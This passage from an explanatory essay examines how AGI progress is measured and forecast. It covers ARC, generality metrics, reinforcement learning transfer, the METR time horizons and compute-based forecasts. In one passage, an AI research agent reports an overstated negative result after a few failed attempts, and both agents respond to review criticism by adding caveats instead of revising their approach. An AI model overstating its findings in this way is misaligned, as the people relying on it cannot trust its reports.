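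Chollet expects to keep replacing the tests. In 2024 he said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Replacing the tests doesn't move the goalposts, because he set this condition in advance and AI systems can meet it. AI systems are also reaching high scores sooner with each version. They took about five years to approach 90% on the first, less than a year to reach 84.6% on the second, and six months to reach 99.9% on the third, if one accepts that score. Faster progress in general learning would explain this trend, but so would developers starting work on each new format sooner.

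### Breadth and reliability

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure generality directly instead of looking for intelligence behind the scores. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a wide distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't require a single trait that explains the scores, or a fixed list of tasks that every intelligent system must master. On this view, a general factor would be at most a convenient summary of the scores.

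They support this with evidence that models with higher scores on ARC puzzles did not reliably do better at practical tasks, such as answering questions or finding names in a text, or in LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The practical tasks are the fairer check. The comparison with LMArena is weak evidence, because visitors may vote for a pleasant style, and a disagreement between two tests doesn't show which one is wrong.

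Models with the same average score can also differ in reliability. Suppose tasks come in four levels of difficulty. One model solves everything on the two easiest levels and nothing on the others, and a second solves half the tasks on every level. Both average 50%, but users of the first model know which tasks they can trust it with. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty. The first model rightly scores higher than the second on this measure. But a model that solves all four levels scores lower than either, because its successes are more spread out, so the measure makes sense only alongside the average.

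The distribution of tasks is a harder problem, because someone has to choose it. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a test of long work tasks in 11 fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and Astra scored 9.6%. Safety filters lowered both scores, and Astra would have come first without the three fields most affected. Every model scored zero in law. Astra would score close to perfect on a distribution of ARC games but very low on one of GDPx tasks.

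### Is generality the right aim?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the problem is generality itself. They say humans seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any important task people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

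Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy must do worse if it spreads that energy over more tasks. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but if learning one task helps with the next, a generalist can beat a specialist with the same resources. Language models get much of their value from this transfer between tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but Lattimore and Hutter's reply to the theorem showed that it is a poor guide to real tasks.

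Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to succeed in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither. They are right that no human can learn everything, but a system can handle a very wide range of tasks without handling all of them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means. Their measure is close to Chollet's, although they call his definition inconsistent because it describes human intelligence as general "in a limited sense". The practical difference is that they would count a collection of excellent specialized systems as success, so AI could transform the economy while scores for breadth hardly changed.

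### Requirements without a test

A system might also do well on every available benchmark and still lack something that general intelligence requires. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 such requirements, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. A witness in court, for instance, has to be able to refer to what happened. Bakshi argues that progress on one requirement doesn't bring progress on the others, and that existing benchmarks don't cover the full list. If so, a model's average benchmark score could keep rising while the model made no progress on some requirements.

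His discussion of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, gives an example of a gap in testing. In one 2024 study, GPT-4 models matched or exceeded people on most of a set of standard tests. In another, language models did much worse when researchers reworded the problems to try to make them fail. The first result alone would suggest that the models have this ability, but neither result settles whether they do.

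The weakness of the list is that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so it is hard to distinguish what general intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. People once saw skill at chess as a mark of general intelligence, for example. Bakshi tries to avoid this problem by including only properties that any general intelligence would need. He defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire and use skills in any domain, so experiments could correct his list. If a machine had this ability but lacked one of the 23 properties, that property would not be a requirement.

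## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

Most benchmarks cover only checkable tasks, meaning those a program can grade. Since 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from reinforcement learning on such tasks, chiefly in mathematics and programming, and success on them has become a new proxy for general intelligence. But much of what people do, including most scientific research, is open-ended. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended work, models could get perfect scores in mathematics and still be bad at scientific research.

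### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. The models whose gains did carry over were mostly trained by reinforcement learning, while the others had learned by imitating worked solutions.

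The public models also differed in size, design and data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They took one model with 14 billion parameters and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are their average scores on three groups of four tests:

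| Subject of the tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday facts | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% in place of 51.0%, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0%.)

Most of the improvement in the second row came from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4%. The copy trained by imitation improved by a similar amount, so the original model may have failed this test mainly because its answers were in the wrong format. Excluding that test, reinforcement learning still raised the average by about 9.5 points, compared with about 1 point for imitation.

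The third row needs similar caution because the original model had not yet been trained to answer requests, and it scored only 10% on a test of answering questions in conversation. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 28.2% but hardly changed the score for following instructions. The clearest result in this row is that training by imitation more than halved the average.

Huan and colleagues' explanation is that imitation trains a model to reproduce someone else's wording, while reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own attempts and so changes it less. Consistent with this, they found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal values and word probabilities less than imitation did. The words that reinforcement learning affected most were connectives such as "But" and "So", which organise an argument in any subject.

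This is good evidence that practice at mathematics can help with other subjects. But a program could grade the answers on all 12 tests, so the experiment shows that skill carried over from one kind of checkable task to others. It can't show whether the model got better at open-ended work.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Transfer could also run out, if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is:

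1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 54%. With 128 attempts, the original model would solve nearly all 100 problems, but the trained one would solve only 60.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

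Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes on a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. A wrong program is also very unlikely to pass every test by chance. They concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied did not create fundamentally new ways of reasoning, though imitating a stronger model could. Neither method is clearly best, however, because the comparison by Huan and colleagues suggests that imitation may damage other abilities that reinforcement learning preserves.

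Together, the two studies suggest why training on mathematics helps in other subjects. The original model may already have been able to reason step by step, and reinforcement learning may have made it do so more often in every subject. If so, the benefit would be real but limited by what the model had already learned from text.

However, making a model more reliable can have the same practical effect as giving it a new ability. Suppose a job has 30 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about one job in 800. At 98% per step, it will finish more than half, so it becomes useful without learning anything new about any step. Training may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a paper cited in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), makes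 this claim in its title.

The 2026 chess experiments by Shen and colleagues gave some support to both sides, because reinforcement learning mostly made the larger models more reliable but sometimes also brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely. Yue and colleagues, who studied public models from 2025 or earlier, thought longer training or more interaction with an environment might produce abilities that the original models lacked. Even then, a model can earn a reward only for something it tries. If it has a one in a billion chance of producing the idea a problem needs, training will almost never have a chance to reinforce that idea.

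### Six days on an unanswered question

A direct test of open-ended work needs a question that no program can grade and a person qualified to judge the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

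Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent, a language model with software that lets it use a computer and work unsupervised. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate allowance for experiments and full web access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

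The agents did the engineering with human help on only one software fault. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote up the results. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own.

The agents did badly when those ideas ran into trouble. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within 14 hours, the other had rejected all six approaches it considered, using small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

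Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software to find out whether the choice of model or software explained the first agent's result. The new agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. It used real data, whereas the first agent had relied on artificial examples, but it also ended with a negative result and no original contribution.

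Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The scores were so low that such biases are unlikely to have changed the verdict. But nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question and six days, so the results don't show how far the agents fell short of a person under the same conditions. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, might do better.

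Some of the failures look easier to correct than others. Both papers were over the page limit, and a developer can grade an agent on whether it obeys a limit like that or spends its budget sensibly. Grading the decision to abandon an idea is much harder, because nobody knows what would have happened if the agent had continued.

One possible solution is to use judgements like the AI reviewer's as rewards in training. If models can judge research better than they can produce it, this could turn open-ended research into a checkable task. But the reviewer was given only poor papers, so even rejecting all of them would not show that it could tell good research from poor.

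### New results that a program can check

Machines have done better on unsolved mathematical problems than on the two NeurIPS questions, although the problems are at least as unfamiliar to a model. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind built in 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. DeepMind reported that the system improved on known results in mathematics and computing. In other experiments, agents found faster ways to train a small language model than people had.

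These results show that models can do more than repeat what people have already written. They also show that a task can be new without being open-ended, as long as someone can check the result. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a program can check one written in a formal language almost instantly. AlphaEvolve could keep searching because it got immediate feedback on which of its changes had helped, while the agents working on the NeurIPS questions had no such feedback.

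Even when a computer can check proofs, people must still state problems correctly and decide which ones deserve attention. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly types "some even number" instead of "every even number", the checker will accept a one-line proof, 4 = 2 + 2, because it cannot detect the error in the statement. Choosing problems also takes skill. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and other mathematicians admired his talent for choosing them. A program that solved one would have made a discovery, but Erdős would already have done the open-ended work of choosing the problem.

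### More code and a little more software

Programming includes both checkable and open-ended work. Tests can check whether a function sorts a list correctly, but not whether anyone needs the product it belongs to. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who didn't, and compared how their work changed.

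The study measured coding activity by the number of commits, which are saved changes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effect shrank as the work got closer to a finished product. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. LeadDev instead reports a 20% increase in releases, and a 741% increase in lines of code from autonomous agents.

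Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to a weak link, the human work that each piece of code still needs before anyone can use it. They estimated how easily AI can make up for a shortage of this work, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra AI effort can't replace human effort at all, and higher values mean that it can replace more. Their estimate was 0.25. If AI coding and human work start at 1 each and matter equally, this value gives:

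output = (½ × coding^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human work stays at 1, output rises only to about 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise it to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but they give an increase close to the one Demirer and colleagues observed.

They also found moderately more new apps in four online marketplaces but no increase in total use. This shows that a large gain on the checkable part of a job may do much less to achieve the job's purpose. It doesn't prove that the new apps were bad, because people have limited time to use apps.

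Demirer and colleagues measured people working with AI, so the weak link could disappear if models learned to do the remaining work too. Their elasticity was estimated while people reviewed most of the code, and it may not hold once they stop. The data are better evidence against counting commits or lines of code as progress than against AI one day managing a whole project.

### What justifies the induction?

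In 2025 Benson-Tilsen argued with another AI safety researcher, Abram Demski, about whether AI's success on familiar tasks would spread to new ones. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen tried to reconstruct the reasoning of people who were confident that general AI would arrive soon. In this reconstruction, they accept that AI systems may still do much worse at truly novel tasks, but argue that the list of tasks AI can do keeps growing, so it will soon include those too. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified the last step.

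Demski first pointed to a trend in which, by his rough comparison, GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learned from text written by humans, so one might expect them to stop right there. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

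Demski also argued that developers had already raised this ceiling twice by changing their methods. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote it. In 2022 developers added training on human ratings, which let a model improve as long as people could recognise a better answer, even if they couldn't have written it. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which needs no human judge for each answer. He expected further changes when this method stalled too.

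An audience member compared this to whack-a-mole, saying that even if Demski had an answer to each known weakness of language models, he should expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can keep fixing new weaknesses for as long as they like, because a failed attempt to make AI more capable usually wastes only time and money.

His reply shows that developers can keep trying, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how fast they will succeed, and two changes of method are little evidence for one. Both changes also depended on finding a new source of feedback, first human raters and then automatic graders. AI reviewers are an obvious candidate for the next source in open-ended research, but nobody has shown that they can tell good research from bad reliably enough.

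Benson-Tilsen thought that models were unlikely to learn the missing algorithmic ideas from human writing, because people publish their conclusions and leave out most of the false starts that led to them. He also thought that language models copied concepts from human text, whereas children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it.

Demski accepted that models were bad at novel tasks. He could have a long and accurate conversation with one about category theory, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. He thought the cause might be training that rewards a model for satisfying the user, or models being too small, and that developers could correct either. He also thought models were already slightly creative, because they could sometimes write out the code of an unknown function after training only on examples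 of its inputs and outputs. Benson-Tilsen thought the model was only attaching a name to something it already had.

Kirgis and colleagues' results fit each position only in part. The agents proposed sensible first ideas on questions whose answers were not public, which is more than one would expect from Benson-Tilsen's view. But they couldn't develop those ideas when the first experiments failed, and the ability to do so is close to the one he thought was missing.

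### Can AI research supply the rest?

Demski had another answer that didn't require models to be creative. If AI did most of the laborious work of AI research, human researchers would have more time to think, and new methods would arrive faster. Models could stay weak in some areas and catch up later, as long as they kept improving at the work that produces better models.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would speed up research somewhat, but he doubted that it would more than double the pace of the research that mattered. He had in mind ideas that most researchers never have, and he thought ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce them ten times as fast. He also thought that the leading companies were working on something else, so it wouldn't matter if they did it three times faster.

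AI companies' own figures show rapid growth in the use of AI for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these figures. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. It also compared the choices that people and Claude made at decision points in AI research, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

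Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, and most of them measure activity rather than results. LeadDev reported an increase in code of about the same size, 741%, for developers on GitHub, but their releases rose by only 20% or 30%. The comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring judgement, but making one good decision in a project is easier than directing a project for six days.

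Cunningham and colleagues also asked how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. By a self-sustaining acceleration, they mean that progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more people or computing power. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

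- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

For the first quantity, they used estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1. For the third, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by about 15%, because 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

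They then made a rough estimate of the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since quadrupled, each point raised it by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At this rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.35%, and so on. The improvements shrink toward zero and add up to about 2.5%.

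This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, because Anthropic staff were judging their own productivity. The staff were also describing their work at the time of Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points were counted using a different model. If productivity had only doubled, each point would have added about 4%.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10%, the last eight must have multiplied it by about 3.6 to reach the same total. Each recent point would then have added about 17%, enough to pass the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency is improving tenfold each year. If research effort is still only tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is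 below their estimate of 9%. They conclude that the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet but seems to be getting stronger.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. The researchers expect the fastest gains on easily checked work, such as software and parts of mathematics, while messier work may advance slowly.

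Progress could also stall within AI research itself. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the cost of that stage reduces the total from $100 million to $75 million, but halving it again saves only another $12.5 million, and the total can't fall below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. The ideas Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing may have to come from that design work.

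Demski's answer therefore depends on narrow progress eventually leading to broad progress. A discovery about learning itself could make this happen. For example, a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and the same method might work in subjects where examples are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but they think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

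## Can progress on a proxy be turned into a date?

To get a date from a falling prediction loss, a forecaster has to say how low the loss must go. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to calculate this, called the Direct Approach. They wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their threshold was the ability to do scientific work, and they reasoned that a model has this ability if nobody can tell its papers from a scientist's. So they asked how much text a judge would need to tell the two apart.

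### How much text gives a model away?

The calculation starts with the excess loss, which is the model's prediction loss minus the entropy of the text. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues calculates it by adding a penalty for limited model size to a penalty for limited training data. Barnett and Besiroglu measured it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A perfect judge would know how probable each token is in human writing and in the model's. The judge would start with even odds and update them at every token. If the next token has a probability of 0.22 in human writing and 0.20 in the model's, the odds that a human wrote the text go up by a factor of 1.1. When a human did write the text, the average logarithm of this factor is exactly the excess loss.

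At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, each token therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.01 on a geometric average. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

ln(100) / 0.01 = 4.605 / 0.01 ≈ 460 tokens

or roughly 350 words. Halving the excess loss doubles this length. Real judges are worse than the perfect one, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the length by a slowdown factor. If people need 50 times as much text, for example, the model can pass as human for about 23,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper.

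The scaling law then gives the computing power needed for each excess loss. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, and the best split between model size and data, the results are:

| Operations used in training | Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens a perfect judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 21 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.054 | 86 |
| 10³² | 0.013 | 350 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.0032 | 1,450 |
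| 10⁴⁰ | 0.00077 | 6,000 |

Every hundredfold increase in computation roughly doubles the length. Reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 6 × 10³² operations, a billion times as many as Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

These figures are very sensitive to the estimate of entropy. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted the law to data reconstructed from the original paper and estimated the entropy at 1.82 nats per token, up from 1.69. The two versions predict similar losses for existing models, but reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 3 × 10³⁰ operations with the new constants, 200 times fewer than with the old ones.

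Data may also run out before computing power does. With the law's original constants, training with 6 × 10³² operations would ideally use about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. One study estimates the stock of public human text at around 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens and projects that language models will use it up between 2026 and 2032. The law does not predict how well artificial text could replace human text.

### Does imitation require competence?

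*Now this is forecasting* explains that the method assumes an AI whose output is indistinguishable from a human's can perform as well as a human. A strict version of this assumption is a theorem. If a model's total excess loss over a whole document is *d* nats, its documents and human documents pass any yes-or-no test, such as whether a proof is valid or a drug design works, at rates that differ by at most √(*d*/2). With *d* = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so a model that imitated mathematicians this closely would prove theorems about as often as they do.

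But the strict version is useless in practice. For a 10,000-token paper, it requires an excess loss of two millionths of a nat per token, which by the law above would take more than 10⁵⁶ operations.

The Direct Approach uses a much looser standard, which is whether a human judge would notice the difference between the model's writing and a person's. The assumption could fail here because a judge might miss a subtle error that ruins a proof. A model could then pass as a mathematician for many pages without being able to do the mathematics.

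A model's own writing can also be worse than its loss suggests, because the loss measures how well the model predicts human text. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it assigns a probability of 0.001 to gibberish at every token. Its excess loss is 0.001 nats per token, so the perfect judge needs about 4,600 tokens of human text to be sure that a human wrote it. But when the model writes 4,600 tokens, it produces gibberish about five times, and the judge can tell from the first instance that a human didn't write the text.

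In other ways the standard is too demanding. A system can do useful research without copying scientists' turns of phrase, and a judge might recognise a machine because its work is better than a person's. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train for success directly, instead of waiting for imitation to become good enough. These are the reasons to treat the result as an upper bound on the computing power required. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes the method as a way to bound the requirement, and adds that the outputs are not its authors' all-things-considered views. The result is an upper bound only if the scaling law holds far beyond the tested range and if passing as human brings competence.

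### The last fractions of a bit

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen had already given a reason to expect competence from the final improvements in prediction. He argued, much as in the best version of Tyler's position, that once a model has used up the easy gains from spelling and grammar, it can improve only by getting causes, motives and facts right. For example, a model hardly lowers its average loss by never letting a character open an umbrella she left on a train a chapter earlier, but it has to keep track of the story to avoid that mistake.

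Gwern estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and thought that a model which predicted every string of text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand. He also used the scaling law in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to calculate that a thousand times as much computation would reduce the loss from 1.73 to 1.24 nats per token. He asked what abilities this reduction would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained over GPT-2.

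Later models improved a great deal, so Gwern was right to expect more than better punctuation. But his calculation also shows how little can be predicted from the loss alone. The GPT-3 law had no term for entropy, so it allowed the loss to keep falling towards zero. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that no model could get below 1.69. They used different text and tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a forecaster who doesn't know the minimum loss can't tell which fractions of a bit are the last ones. Gwern's essay also gave no rule for converting a particular loss into a particular ability. Barnett and Besiroglu supplied such a rule, but it depends on their assumption about imitation.

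### From computing power to a year

To turn a requirement in operations into a date, a forecaster must still project how fast computing power will grow. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. They multiply these factors to get about 11, then round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute".

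People who accept the general method differ widely over how much computation is needed. One contributor to *A proposed method for forecasting AI* took 10⁴⁰ operations as a hard upper bound and 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ as a central estimate. In a forum discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, someone replying to a critic gave a central estimate of about 10³², with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

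Rapid growth turns these huge differences into modest differences in years. Suppose this year's largest training run is worth 10²⁷ operations with the algorithms of 2023:

| Operations required | Years at 10 times a year | Years if spending stops growing (4.5 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 3 | 5 |
| 10³² | 5 | 8 |
| 10³⁵ | 8 | 12 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 13 | 20 |

The last requirement is ten billion times the first, but if computing power grows tenfold a year, it is met only ten years later. A forecaster can therefore produce a fairly narrow range of dates while knowing very little about what the task requires. The range looks narrow because the forecaster assumes that some amount of computing power would be enough. Genewein and colleagues consider growth in computing power fairly easy to forecast, but they call the question of how it will translate into capabilities "hard to answer".

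### Starting from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model based its estimate of the computation required on biology instead of prediction loss. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra roughly estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed 10⁴¹ operations. Other anchors fell between these two, including several based on the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain. She divided her probability among the anchors and got a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

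Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022 without producing transformative AI. This counts against the lowest anchor, but Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%. She made a larger error in the other direction by underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of about 16 over a decade. At the threefold annual improvement that Genewein and colleagues use, the factor would be about 59,000.

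*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, discusses the record of Cotra's model. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and analyses that put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030. Some critics suspect that a model with so many adjustable inputs will tend to produce whatever date its author's colleagues find respectable, but this is very hard to test.

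All these revisions concern how fast computing power and algorithms improve. They don't test the assumption that a machine with the brain's computing power would have the brain's abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe this as "assumed rather than demonstrated". If the assumption is false, the forecast date could be wrong even when every input is correct.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what models can do instead of relying on loss or comparisons with the brain. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, they fit a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

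Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

1 / (1 + *t*/60)

It then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of 36 seconds or less.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

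Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, these rates lead to the following dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

A stricter standard of success delays these dates. On the curve above, the 99% horizon is 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon. If the curve keeps its shape, an agent would reach a given length at 99% reliability about six and a half doublings after reaching it at 50%, which is more than two years at four months per doubling.

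METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so one or two successes can change the estimate a lot. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the shape of curve the researchers chose. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling and cut recent values by up to 20%. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast by less than six weeks, but the size of that correction doesn't show how large the error could be for an agent that succeeds at most of the longest tasks.

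A new set of tasks can also change the trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old test would therefore become 5.8 months on the new test, with no change in the systems. The 1.2 estimate is imprecise because it comes from only seven systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

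METR's trend is much faster than the Direct Approach would suggest. On the constants used above, the length of text a model can imitate doubles with every hundredfold increase in computation, which takes two years if computation grows tenfold a year. METR's horizon doubles in about four months. The two lengths measure different things, but one would expect a gap like this if imitation is a slow way to achieve useful work and the Direct Approach gives only an upper bound on the computation needed.

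### Is task length one quantity?

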